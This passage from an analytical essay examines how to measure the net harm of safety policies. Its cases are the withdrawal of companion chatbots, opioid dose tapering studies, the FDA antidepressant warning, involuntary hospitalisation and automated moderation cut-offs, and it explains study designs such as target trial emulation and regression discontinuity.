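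If a regulator can foresee that companies will respond to rules by closing features, a fair account of the rules would count the harm of closure among their effects, even though no article requires closure. The companies share the responsibility, because the government issued the rules on 10 April and they had 96 days to prepare. That was enough time to phase features out over a longer period than Character.AI did. Without data on the users, nobody can say how many needed a longer phase-out.

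### What continued use does to people

All the evidence so far is about the pain of losing a companion chatbot. To know whether withdrawing one does net harm, we also need to know how people would have fared if they had kept it.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Continued use was associated with lower well-being, as were using chatbots for companionship and confiding in them. Time spent with other people in person accounted for much of the link, since heavier users had less of it and people who had less of it felt worse.

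The effects were very small. Someone whose use at the start was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later through continued use. In therapy research, even 0.2 counts as a small effect. Zhang and colleagues expect the effects to vary between users, so a few may be seriously harmed even though the average effect is small.

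The direction of cause is also uncertain. The researchers took account of how people felt at the start, which is an advantage over a single survey. But they measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being together in the second survey. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to a chatbot as a result, and the data would look much the same. Nearly 63% of the original participants were missing by then, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return.

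Of those who did return, 108 had stopped using chatbots. They are the study's closest equivalent to people who lose access, but they stopped by choice. The study also included no minors, so it offers only indirect support for banning teenagers from using chatbots.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), a Finnish-led study, suggests something similar. It compared people who posted in forums such as Replika's with Reddit users who did not use companions, and also drew on users' own descriptions of their experiences.

 

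Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that many users had somewhere to open up and could rehearse difficult conversations, such as one with a boss. Their emotional reliance could also gradually deepen. The researchers say that this doesn't settle whether relying on AI for support is good or bad for people, and that the answer depends heavily on context.

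*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* has a comparison group, which makes it more informative than a study of companion users alone. But people who seek out a companion may already be at greater risk of worsening mental health than people who don't. Distress on Replika's forum after February 2023 is also hard to interpret, because it might come from using the app or from losing part of it. Researchers studying long-term use have to separate the two, or they will count the harm of a withdrawal as a harm of the product.

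Experiments can avoid some of these problems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness among 625 ChatGPT users (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*).

### One crisis in two columns

A 14-year-old who had talked intensively with a Character.AI chatbot for months died by suicide in 2024. A lawsuit alleges that the product encouraged emotional dependency and lacked adequate safeguards. Suicide generally has several causes, and these are allegations rather than findings. But the case helped build support for restrictions on minors' use of companion chatbots, and people who cite it count it as a harm of using them.

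Suppose a different teenager has talked to a companion for hours every day for a year. She loses access in November, and in December she needs hospital care after harming herself. Suppose also that we could somehow know she would have been safe that winter if she had kept the companion, and also if she had never had one. Then the withdrawal caused her self-harm compared with letting her continue, and the product caused it compared with her never having started. Both claims are true because they use different counterfactuals.

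So a critic of the ban can count her crisis as harm from losing access, while a critic of the company can count it as harm from use. Adding the two totals together would count the same crisis twice. Her distress also doesn't prove that the companion was bad for her, since people grieve for good friends too. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient.

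Which column to use depends on the decision. For teenagers who already have companions, a ban should be compared with letting them continue, so her crisis counts against it. For younger children who have not started, it should be compared with a future in which they do. A ban can spare them both the harms of use and the pain of losing a companion later, but it also denies them any benefits.

A ban therefore tends to cause harm early and prevent it later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ban causes ten serious harms in its first month and then prevents four a year among current and future users. A study covering about a month, as the Reddit studies did, would find nearly all of the harms caused and almost none of those prevented. After three years, the ban would have prevented 12 harms, slightly more than it caused. But most of the ten people hurt in the first month would not be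 the ones who benefited later, and a gentler ending might have spared some of them while still preventing the 12 later harms.

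## Patient records after opioid doses were cut

Reddit posts can show that people were upset in the weeks after a company withdrew a chatbot, but not whether more of them ended up in hospital over the following year. Medical records can show this for patients whose opioid doses were cut. From about 2016, many American doctors reduced or stopped opioid painkillers for patients who had taken them for months or years, largely in the name of safety. Insurers, health services and death registries recorded much of what happened next, which left unusually good data for a safety policy that took away something people depended on.

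### How a voluntary guideline hardened

Opioids are strong painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. American doctors prescribed four times as much of them in 2010 as in 1999, and deaths from overdoses involving prescription opioids rose about as fast, according to *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022). Very little evidence showed that the drugs helped with chronic pain for longer than a year. In 2016, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, issued a guideline with 12 voluntary recommendations for primary care doctors. It advised caution above a daily dose equivalent to 50 milligrams of morphine, and tapering when a patient's opioids no longer did more good than harm.

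Other organisations turned the 2016 guideline's recommendations into limits. Some states and health systems capped doses with few exceptions. Some policies also covered cancer patients, whom the guideline had excluded, and some doctors cut doses quickly without the patient's agreement or dropped the patient. Dowell and colleagues write that such actions contributed to untreated pain, withdrawal symptoms, overdose and suicidal behaviour. Two of them had also written the 2016 guideline, so they have some interest in blaming the way others applied it. But doctors had reasons to go further than the guideline recommended. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* (Kertesz, Varley and colleagues, 2025) mentions pressure from policymakers and pharmacies that refused to fill prescriptions because they feared liability.

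In April 2019, the Food and Drug Administration warned of serious harm from stopping opioids suddenly and required new labels recommending gradual, individual tapers. The Department of Health and Human Services issued a similar warning that September. In its revised 2022 guideline, the CDC said that doctors and others should not treat its recommendations as "inflexible standards of care".

### Patients who stopped and patients who continued

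Some of the evidence behind the FDA's warning came from the health service for US veterans. Its researchers shared early results with the agency in autumn 2018, according to Oliva and Trafton (2023) in *Data and Design*. The full study, *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose* (Oliva, Bowe and colleagues, 2020), covered 1,394,102 patients, of whom 2,887 died by overdose or suicide. It compared the rates of these deaths in patients who stopped opioids and patients who continued, using hazard ratios, where 2 means twice the rate. The ratio was 1.67 for patients who had taken opioids for up to 30 days and 6.77 for those who had taken them for more than 400 days.

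We would expect this steep rise with length of treatment if stopping a drug harms people who have come to depend on it. But people probably also stop for different reasons after longer treatment. Someone who stops after three weeks has usually recovered from an injury, while someone who stops after two years may have done so because a doctor discovered they were misusing the drug. The study had no information on why anyone stopped.

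This problem, called confounding by indication, occurs when the reason for a treatment decision also affects the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping has no effect. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have begun to misuse their opioids and have a 5% risk of an overdose or suicide attempt in the next year, while the other 900 have a risk of 0.5%. Doctors stop the prescriptions of half of the first group and a tenth of the second. The 140 patients who stop then have an average risk of 2.1%, and the 860 who continue have an average risk of 0.76%, so stopping looks nearly three times as dangerous as continuing.

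In *Patient outcomes following opioid dose reduction among patients with chronic opioid therapy*, Hallvik, El Ibrahimi and colleagues studied 14,596 people in Oregon who had been taking high doses and were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Those who stopped abruptly had 3.63 times the rate of fatal or nonfatal suicide events seen in patients whose dose later held steady or rose. The ratio was 4.47 for those whose dose had fallen by at least half in the four weeks before they stopped. This second figure describes people who stopped completely after a steep cut, so it is weak evidence about the risk of a gentle taper, though other papers sometimes cite it as the risk of tapering.

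These ratios are also very imprecise. Only about five people in the comparison group had a suicide event, and the plausible range for the first ratio is 1.4 to 9.3. The comparison group was also odd. Merrill points out in *Risks Associated With Prescription Opioid Dose Decrease or Discontinuation* that nobody in the study was on a truly stable dose, because patients entered it only once their dose had dropped below 50 milligrams.

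Another reason for doubt is that, for patients who stopped opioids, Hallvik and colleagues began counting events 28 days before the stop. If a patient attempted suicide in those four weeks and the doctor ended the prescription as a result, the attempt would count as a harm of stopping.

### Patients compared with themselves

Comparing each person with their own past is one way to deal with differences between people. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, did this for 19,377 patients whose dose fell by at least 15% after a year at a stable dose. They skipped the first 12 months after the taper began, to leave out the immediate upheaval, then counted events for up to another year.

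Once patients had settled on a lower dose, their hospital and emergency visits for overdose or withdrawal rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100 patients per year, and visits for a mental health crisis rose from 3.0 to 4.4. After adjustment, these rates were 1.57 and 1.52 times the earlier ones, respectively. The researchers had expected to find fewer crises.

Comparing the same patients before and after a taper rules out the effects of anything that stays the same, such as a difficult childhood, but not those of a divorce or a new illness around the time of the taper. The period before the taper was also unusually calm, because patients needed a year of steady doses to enter the study and a crisis tends to disrupt prescriptions. Some increase in crises was therefore likely even without a taper. Fenton and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing them with patients who had not tapered, and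 the tapered patients still did worse.

A year after the taper began, about a quarter of patients were back near their starting dose, and they overdosed at 1.93 times the earlier rate. Among patients who had stopped altogether, the ratio was 0.86, which is no clear change. This is puzzling, because if the lower dose itself caused the harm, we would expect the larger increase among patients who had stopped. Perhaps doses that go down and up again are dangerous. *Association Between Opioid Dose Variability and Opioid Overdose* found that patients with the most variable doses had 3.3 times the odds of overdose of those with the steadiest. Or perhaps some patients' lives were becoming chaotic, which disrupted their prescriptions and also put them at risk.

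A newer study of emergency visits, *Abrupt opioid medication dose reductions* (Fomeche and Rastegar, 2026), used a similar comparison. It found that abrupt cuts were associated with more visits for mental health or drug problems, while modest cuts were not.

In *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, Kennedy, Crabtree and colleagues (2022) tried to account for circumstances that change over time. They followed 14,037 people in British Columbia for a median of 3.7 years and repeatedly estimated how likely each person was to continue, taper or stop opioids, based on their health, other drugs and hospital stays. They then gave more weight to people whose treatment was unlikely given their history, which makes the groups alike on everything the records contain.

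Stopping opioids raised the overdose rate by a factor of 1.44 in people without a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, the medical term for opioid addiction, and by a factor of 3.18 in people who had the disorder but were not receiving medication for it. However, a gap of seven days in someone's supply counted as stopping, and 91% of the patients had at least one such gap. Many of these gaps may have been late refills rather than stops imposed by a doctor or policy.

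### Writing down the trial first

Kennedy and colleagues also acknowledge that, to count as tapered, a patient had to live long enough to have two dose cuts in a row. This creates immortal time bias, which makes a treatment look safer than it is because people who die early cannot join the treated group.

Target trial emulation, developed by Hernán and Robins among others, is a method for avoiding such mistakes. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would have run if they could, then copy each part of it as closely as the records allow. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to American insurance claims from 2010 to 2018.

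| Part of the trial | In a real trial | In the insurance records |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | People on a long-term dose who could reasonably taper | Adults with six steady months at 50 milligrams or more, no cancer and no sign of misuse |
| Arms | Keep the dose, taper it or stop at once | No lasting cut; a cut of at least 15% for two months running; or a cut that reached zero by the second of those months |
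| Assignment | By chance | By what happened, with weights to correct for recorded differences |
| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The end of the six steady months, for everyone |
| Outcome | Overdose, suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt | Diagnosis codes for the same events over about 11 months |

It could take four months to see from the records which arm a patient belonged to, whereas in a real trial everyone's arm is known on the first day. If a patient overdosed in the second month, before any change in dose, a simple analysis would count that overdose in the "keep the dose" arm, even though the patient might have been about to taper.

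Larochelle and colleagues therefore made three copies of each patient, one per arm. Each copy stayed in the analysis until the patient's real dose no longer fitted its arm. The early overdose counts in all three arms because it fitted all three plans. Removing copies can leave an arm with unusually healthy or sick people, so the researchers gave the remaining copies extra weight to represent similar copies that had been removed.

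The study covered 415,123 episodes of steady treatment in 199,836 people. With a stable dose, 0.96% had an overdose or suicide event, compared with 1.10% with a taper, a risk ratio of 1.15. The absolute increase before rounding was 0.15 percentage points (plausible range 0.03 to 0.26), or one extra event for about every 670 people tapered.

For abrupt stopping, the risk was 1.28% and the ratio 1.34, but only 6,886 episodes were in this group at the end of the four months. The plausible range for the ratio, from 0.97 to 1.79, includes both no difference and an effect several times as large as that of tapering, so this result is not evidence that stopping suddenly is safe.

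As a net harm sum, this outcome combines overdose, which the policy was supposed to prevent, with suicidal crisis, which it might cause. The total was slightly worse with a taper. Overdoses alone showed no clear change, though the estimate pointed to an increase with a taper. But the sum gives a suicidal thought the same weight as an overdose and leaves out pain, quality of life, and people who died without reaching medical care. It also ends after 11 months, and a lower dose might have prevented more harm after that.

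The effect also varied by dose. Tapering added 0.39 points of risk among people taking at least 200 milligrams a day, but made no detectable difference among those taking 50 to 89. A fixed cap forces the largest cuts on people taking the highest doses, whom tapering seemed to hurt most in this study.

### Why the estimates shrank

Better methods must explain some of the fall from 6.77 to 1.15. Larochelle and colleagues excluded people with signs of misuse. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, leaving out the 100 who misuse their drugs would remove the false effect completely. They also began follow-up at the same point for everyone. Many other studies had weaker controls. In *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, Dhillon, Gou and colleagues judged that only ten of the 15 observational studies they reviewed had adjusted appropriately for differences between patients.

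But the two ratios also measure different things. The veterans' figure is for deaths after stopping opioids, while the other is mostly for non-fatal events after a dose cut, typically of about 30%. Larochelle and colleagues studied people on a steady dose who had commercial insurance or private Medicare plans and showed no sign of misuse. A policy that cuts everyone's dose also reaches people with addictions, who may respond differently. In British Columbia, stopping was associated with a larger rise in overdoses among people with addictions than among other patients, but tapering was associated with no rise. Excluding people with signs of misuse makes the estimate more trustworthy for the remaining patients but leaves the effect on the excluded patients unmeasured.

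A fairer comparison is with an earlier study that used the same insurance database and a similar definition of long-term treatment. It found that tapering was associated with 1.3 times the rate of overdose and 2.4 times the rate of suicide attempts. In the emulated trial, the ratio was 1.16 both for overdose and for suicide events, which included suicidal thoughts. The careful design and the exclusions therefore seem to have removed much of the apparent effect on suicide risk, and a smaller share of the apparent effect on overdose, which was smaller to begin with.

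Emulation has a reasonable record. The National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) cites a test in which researchers emulated 32 real trials and got similar results, especially when they could closely match the trial's design. The method doesn't always produce small effects. *Benzodiazepine Discontinuation and Mortality Among Patients Receiving Long-Term Benzodiazepine Therapy* applied it to more than 350,000 people taking benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. Deaths over a year were 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points higher among those who stopped, though the researchers had expected them to be lower. The gap may partly reflect doctors withdrawing sedatives from patients whose health was already failing, since weighting can correct only for recorded differences.

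### When stopping went with fewer overdoses

Several studies found the intended benefit. In Oregon, the patients whose suicide risk rose after stopping opioids had a lower overdose risk, and the hazard ratios for overdose were between 0.36 and 0.62 across the groups whose dose fell. An agency that counted only overdoses would have called the policy a success and missed the rise in suicide risk.

Some of that apparent benefit may come from how Hallvik and colleagues classified patients. They counted anyone who died before stopping as not having stopped. Of the 40 or so overdoses in the group with a stable or rising dose, 27 were fatal, and some of those patients might have stopped later that year if they had lived.

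In British Columbia, tapering was associated with a much lower overdose rate among people with an untreated opioid use disorder (a ratio of 0.31). This result is the most exposed to immortal time bias, and people who manage a taper may also be people whose lives are improving. Tapering made no clear difference in people without the disorder.

*Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (Zhou, Pak and colleagues, 2025) studied 12,866 patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, who had recently become long-term users of high doses. Those who began a taper within three months had about half the overdose rate of those who did not. The researchers, who all work for Kaiser, credit this result to its programme for reducing opioids safely. But both groups were in the same health system, so the comparison can't show what the programme contributed. The comparison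 is also based on 75 people who overdosed, and the study did not count suicides.

Yang, Prajapati and colleagues (2025) found in *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality* that rapid tapering among older Americans was associated with 26% lower odds of overdose but 28% higher odds of death from any cause. The deaths are hard to interpret because a patient who spends their last month in hospital collects no opioids from the pharmacy, and in these data would look like someone whose dose had been cut to zero. The overdose result conflicts with *Association of Opioid Dose Reduction With Opioid Overdose and Opioid Use Disorder*, which linked rapid cuts to more overdoses over four years among 19,443 privately insured patients in North Carolina.

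The original worry about opioids still has support, since the National Academies concluded that starting veterans on higher doses, or raising their doses, increased deaths. But starting a drug and stopping it are different decisions and must be compared with different alternatives, much as a ban on companion chatbots affects teenagers who already have one differently from children who don't. The evidence for prescribing less to new patients is therefore a poor guide to what happens when doctors take opioids away from existing ones.

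### From prescriptions to software

The clearest parallel with software is how the policy spread. The CDC wrote flexible advice, and organisations worried about liability turned it into rules that were easy to enforce. Kaveladze and colleagues suspect a similar motive behind chatbots' scripted crisis replies. Doubao and Qwen closed companion features that China's rules allowed for adults. In each case, a regulator that read only its own guidance would have missed some of the harm.

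People who stop opioids can go through physical withdrawal and lose their tolerance, and some turn to an illegal supply that in British Columbia often contained fentanyl, a far stronger opioid. A chatbot user faces none of this and can often find a legal substitute within minutes. The opioid ratios therefore can't be used to estimate c, the risk that a safeguard adds, when the safeguard is a refusal or a shutdown.

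Withdrawal symptoms may not explain all of the harm, though. Kertesz and colleagues argue that the official warnings put too much weight on how fast doses are cut, since studies also found more crises after slower cuts and more than a year later. They suggest it may matter whether patients agreed to the taper, were monitored and were offered mental health care. If similar factors matter in software, a company could announce a removal months ahead, reduce access gradually and still hurt people it never checked on.

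Records also have limits that a company would face too. Oliva and Trafton point out that better monitoring can make a policy look worse, because staff who ask about suicidal thoughts record more of them. Researchers also can't use a ratio to explain any single death. Kertesz and colleagues plan to interview 100 to 115 people bereaved by suicides that followed an opioid reduction. They compare this to air safety, where investigators study each crash as well as the statistics on all flights.

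A chatbot company has an advantage over a health insurer because its logs can show exactly why a safeguard acted, whereas the opioid researchers never knew why a dose was cut. But an emulated trial also needs similar people who were treated differently. Doctors disagreed about opioids, so some patients kept their dose while similar patients had theirs cut. If a crisis rule applies to every user whose messages reach a certain level of risk, no comparable users go without the safeguard, and weighting can't create a comparison group.

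## Policy changes and chance assignment as experiments

A crisis rule with a fixed cut-off still leaves one possible comparison group, the users who fall just short of it. Researchers can make other comparisons when a regulator changes a policy on a known date, or when chance decides which doctor a patient sees. In these natural experiments, researchers don't control the change or the assignment, but they can compare the people it affected with those it didn't. The opioid researchers had to adjust for differences between patients. A good natural experiment needs less adjustment because the reason people get different treatment has little to do with their risk.

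### A boxed warning on antidepressants

In October 2004, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, on all antidepressants. An early version of the warning, reprinted in *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (Khan, Arora and Prasad, 2026), summarises 24 short trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. In these trials, 4% of those taking antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. None died by suicide. The FDA told doctors in the warning to weigh this risk against the patient's need for treatment and to watch new patients closely. In 2007, it extended the warning to young adults.

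The warning was a safeguard for young patients, but it could also frighten them, their parents or their doctors away from a treatment that would have helped. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) looked for this effect in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, using records from 11 American health plans. Their design was an interrupted time series, which measures an outcome many times before and after a change. Researchers fit a line to the earlier points and extend it, and the extended line is the counterfactual:

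**Expected rate in quarter t = b₀ + b₁ × t**

**Rate after the change = b₀ + b₁ × t + b₂ + b₃ × quarters since the change**

Here b₀ is the starting level and b₁ the existing trend. The policy change can shift the level at once (b₂), alter the trend (b₃), or both. Lu and colleagues used 15 quarters before the warnings and 24 after. They left out the five quarters from late 2003 to the end of 2004, when the FDA issued several advisories and news coverage was heaviest. They also adjusted for the seasons and allowed the later trend to curve.

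The health plans' records didn't reliably show whether an injury was deliberate, so the researchers counted hospital and emergency visits for poisoning by psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts. The table gives their estimates for the end of 2006, compared with the extended line, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Age | Antidepressant use | Poisonings |
|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | Down 31.0% (0.70 percentage points) | Up 21.7% (4.9% to 38.5%) |
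| 18–29 | Down 24.3% (1.22 points) | Up 33.7% (26.9% to 40.4%) |
| 30–64 | Down 14.5% (1.62 points) | Up 5.2% (−6.5% to 16.9%) |

The increases came to two extra poisonings per 100,000 adolescents and four per 100,000 young adults, or about 77 among the 2.5 million young people in the study. Suicides didn't change in any age group, but the study had little chance of detecting a change among adolescents. Their rates before the warnings work out to three to nine suicides a quarter, so a rise of a fifth would have been indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

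The main strength of the design is that a gradual social change can't easily explain a sudden break in a trend. Its main weakness is that something else may have happened at the same time. Lu and colleagues therefore included adults over 30 as a comparison group, because the warnings weren't about them. But adults' use of antidepressants also fell, by more than twice as many percentage points as adolescents' use, without a clear rise in poisonings among adults.

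Poisonings roughly doubled among adolescent boys and barely changed among adolescent girls, although use fell more among girls (34.6%) than boys (26.2%). This is another puzzle, because if missing treatment caused the poisonings, we might expect the larger increase among girls. Among young adults, the increase was about the same for both sexes.

Ten years later, Soumerai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*. They found 34 studies, 11 of which met their standards for limiting bias. Several of the 11 showed that young people got less mental health care after the warnings, and the review reports marked increases in poisonings and suicide deaths afterward. Only one study measured whether doctors watched patients more closely, which was the purpose of the warnings, and it found no evidence that they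 did. The review shares several authors with the 2014 study, so it is not an independent check on that study.

### Disputes over the poisonings and the trends

Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) argue in *Duty to Warn* that the evidence against the warning is weak. They object first to the use of poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues cited a validation study in which 79.7% of such poisonings were suicide attempts, but that figure came from Canadian patients, and the figure for the study's American patients was 67.2%. The measure also missed about 60% of attempts. Two of the researchers who had validated it co-wrote a reply to Lu and colleagues, saying that it was a poor measure and that five other data sources showed no increase in attempts or suicides.

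A poor measure doesn't by itself create a false increase. If a third of the poisonings were accidents or recreational misuse both before and after 2004, the errors would mostly make a real change harder to detect. But if recreational misuse rose in those years, the study would have counted the extra cases as suicide attempts. Such a rise might also explain why the increase among adolescents was limited to boys, but nobody has shown this.

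Spielmans and colleagues also point out that antidepressant use among the young levelled off more than it plunged. The study measured the 31% fall against the level use would have reached if it had kept rising as it did before the warnings. That level was about 2.25% of adolescents by the end of 2006, while actual use was about 1.55%. If the rise would have slowed without the warnings, the estimate is too high. This problem affects every interrupted time series, and it gets worse the further researchers project the earlier trend.

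Choosing a short period can mislead even more. An influential 2007 study by Gibbons and others linked the warnings to a 14% rise in American youth suicides between 2003 and 2004. As Spielmans and colleagues note, the boxed warning came only in October 2004, and the further rise the study forecast for 2005 did not occur. The FDA's advisories and the news coverage had started in 2003, so they may have had some effect before the boxed warning, but two data points can't show a trend. The same study found a 49% rise in the Netherlands over two years, from 34 deaths to 51. In *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (2020), Whitely, Raven and Jureidini make a similar complaint about how people used such studies in the Australian debate.

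Long periods have the opposite problem, because many other things change during them. Khan and colleagues, writing in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, blame the warning for 5,958 excess deaths among children and young adults. They rely on national suicide rates from 2001 to 2021. But a warning issued in 2004 does not easily explain increases that began years later. The rate among 10- to 14-year-olds in their own chart fell until 2007, and the rate among 15- to 19-year-olds showed no significant rise until after 2009.

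Even the fall in treatment may not last. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* examined the use of SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, in the Netherlands and the UK from 2000 to 2010. Use changed, especially among the young, when the warnings were in the news, but the changes were temporary and use doubled over the decade.

Another objection comes from *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, in which Dawson and Pies (2026) warn against the "ecological fallacy" of inferring cause and effect in individuals from a correlation between population figures. Lu and colleagues accept that their data can't show that the young people who needed hospital care were the ones who had gone without antidepressants. This limit matters a good deal for deciding how to treat a patient, but less for a regulator assessing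 the warning, because net harm depends on whether there were more attempts in total, whoever made them.

There is therefore strong evidence that the warnings reduced treatment, at least for several years, and suggestive evidence that they increased suicide attempts. The warnings may also have spared some young people a bad reaction to a drug. A time series would include that benefit in the total but couldn't show it separately.

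The FDA has kept the warning. Kaiser Permanente's patient page *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants* still described it as current in July 2026. Khan and colleagues asked the FDA to remove the warning and, if necessary, to mention the risk in a less prominent part of the label. They quote a reply defending the warning on the grounds that, without it, a doctor might mistake a reaction to the drug for a sign that the dose is too low, and raise the dose. A plan that the Department of Health and Human Services announced in May 2026 to curb psychiatric prescribing doesn't mention the warning.

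In October 2026, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a more prominent, boxed warning for the leaflets inside antidepressant packets, to be followed in 2027 by a separate safety leaflet for patients. Its chief safety officer said the aim was "not to discourage use". The American warning wasn't meant to discourage use either. Because British researchers know about the change beforehand, they could agree on a better measure of suicide attempts before the new leaflets reach most patients.

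### Which doctor is on duty

A time series needs a change that reaches many people at once, but chance can also produce a comparison one person at a time, if similar people come before decision-makers who differ in strictness. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) used such differences in *A Danger to Self and Others* to study involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hospitalising people against their will is meant to keep them from harming themselves or others. It is much more drastic than anything a chatbot does, but it raises the same question of whether intervening in a crisis helps the people it is done to.

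Physicians hospitalise the people who seem to be in most danger, so comparing people who were hospitalised with people who weren't wouldn't isolate the effect of hospitalisation. But which physician evaluates a person is largely a matter of chance, and some physicians hospitalise a larger share of the people they see. The researchers could therefore compare the patients of physicians who hospitalise more often with the patients of those who do so less often.

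Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict and lenient physicians each evaluate 1,000 similar people. The strict ones hospitalise 800 and the lenient ones 500. Over the next three months, 24 people in the first group die by suicide or overdose, and 21 in the second. The 300 additional hospitalisations go with three additional deaths, so the estimated effect is one death per 100 people hospitalised:

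**Effect of hospitalisation = difference in outcome ÷ difference in hospitalisation rate = 0.3 points ÷ 0.30 = 1.0 percentage point**

Economists call this an instrumental variable analysis. The real study's estimates are about this large. The researchers' *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* reports that hospitalisation raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. It raised the risk of a violent-crime charge by 2.6 points, from a baseline of 3.3%. For every 1,000 people hospitalised, that would mean ten more deaths and 26 more people charged. The paper offers evidence that hospitalisation disrupts people's housing and earnings, which could partly explain these increases.

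These results apply only to people whom some physicians would hospitalise and others would not. In the invented example, every physician would hospitalise 500 people in each group because they are clearly in danger, and would send another 200 home. Only the remaining 300 get different treatment depending on who is on duty. Suppose hospitalisation saves 20 of the 500 clear-cut cases in each group. The difference between the groups is still three deaths, the same as if hospitalisation had saved none of those 500.

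Roughly 43% of the people evaluated in Allegheny County were judgement calls, according to Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The study is a reason to hospitalise fewer people in that group, or to treat them differently in hospital, but not to send home someone whom every physician would keep in. It also can't show whether involuntary hospitalisation as a whole does more good than harm, because that depends on the clear-cut cases too.

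The estimate also depends on three assumptions. Strict and lenient physicians must see similar people, which researchers can partly check by comparing their patients' ages, diagnoses and histories. The physician must affect later outcomes only through the decision to hospitalise. If strict physicians were also worse at calming people down or arranging care for those they sent home, researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to hospitalisation. Finally, a strict physician should hospitalise everyone a lenient one would, plus some others. If the two worried about different kinds of patient, each would hospitalise some people the other would not, so the 300 additional hospitalisations would be a net figure and the estimate would be hard to interpret.

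The outcome measures are also imperfect. An overdose death may be an accident, and a charge depends on police and prosecutors as well as on what the person did. But both come from official records that cover people whether or not they went into hospital, and that coverage would be hard to get from a survey of former patients.

A chatbot company could use this design if its staff review flagged conversations and decide whether to alert a parent or restrict an account. If each case goes to whichever reviewer is free, the company can compare users whose cases went to strict reviewers with users whose cases went to lenient ones. It would learn how intervening affects users in the cases where reviewers disagree.

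Chatbots may offer another version of the same design. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a borderline message once and answer an identical one later. The company could run the same conversation through the model 100 times to measure how often it refuses. Among users whose messages were refused in about half the runs, chance would have decided who got a refusal, so the company could compare those who did with those who got an answer. The comparison couldn't measure the effect of refusing messages that the model always refuses, which probably include the most alarming ones. It would also have to account for differences in the quality of the answers if these were large.

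### Just above and just below a cut-off

Automated systems often turn a score into a yes-or-no decision. A regression discontinuity design compares people whose scores are just above or just below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, someone who scores 71 probably resembles someone who scores 69, but only the first triggers the rule. If the outcome jumps at the cut-off and nothing else changes there, the rule is the likely cause.

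Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied this design to 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scores comments for likely rule-breaking and automatically deletes or hides those that score high enough. Because crossing the cut-off changed a comment's chance of removal but didn't fully determine it, the researchers used a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of removal.

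In threads of 20 comments or fewer, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people in the thread. People whose comments Facebook had deleted also broke fewer rules afterwards. They commented less too, but that effect faded sooner, so deletion seems to have discouraged rule-breaking more than taking part. Hiding a comment had small effects that chance could explain.

This is good evidence that automated enforcement can change behaviour, but it doesn't show whether enforcement harmed the people it acted on. The study measured rule-breaking by how many comments Facebook later deleted or hid, and commenting by how many comments were posted. A person who felt humiliated but carried on commenting politely would look like a success. A company that studied a crisis rule only through its own logs would miss the same kind of harm.

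Suppose a chatbot's crisis classifier scores each message from 0 to 100, and at 70 or above the chatbot gives a helpline number and ends the conversation. With users' consent, the company follows up with them for 90 days and records how many needed hospital care after harming themselves. All the numbers are invented.

| Score | What the chatbot does | Share who needed hospital care |
|---|---|---|
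| 60 to under 65 | Continues | 1.2% |
| 65 to under 70 | Continues | 1.4% |
| 70 to under 75 | Ends the conversation | 1.9% |
| 75 to under 80 | Ends the conversation | 2.1% |

Risk rises with the score by 0.2 percentage points per band on both sides of the cut-off, so comparing simple averages overstates the rule's effect. Average risk is 2.0% for people above the cut-off and 1.3% for people below it, a difference of 0.7 points. Extending the lower trend up to a score of exactly 70 gives 1.5%, and extending the upper trend down to 70 gives 1.8%. The jump at the cut-off is therefore 0.3 points, and the other 0.4 comes from comparing people at different levels of risk.

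If the rule didn't work perfectly, the company would need the fuzzy version. Suppose the company ended 90% of conversations just above 70 and 10% of those just below, where users sometimes set off another filter. Crossing 70 would then raise the chance of being cut off by 80 percentage points, and the estimated effect of being cut off would be 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38 points.

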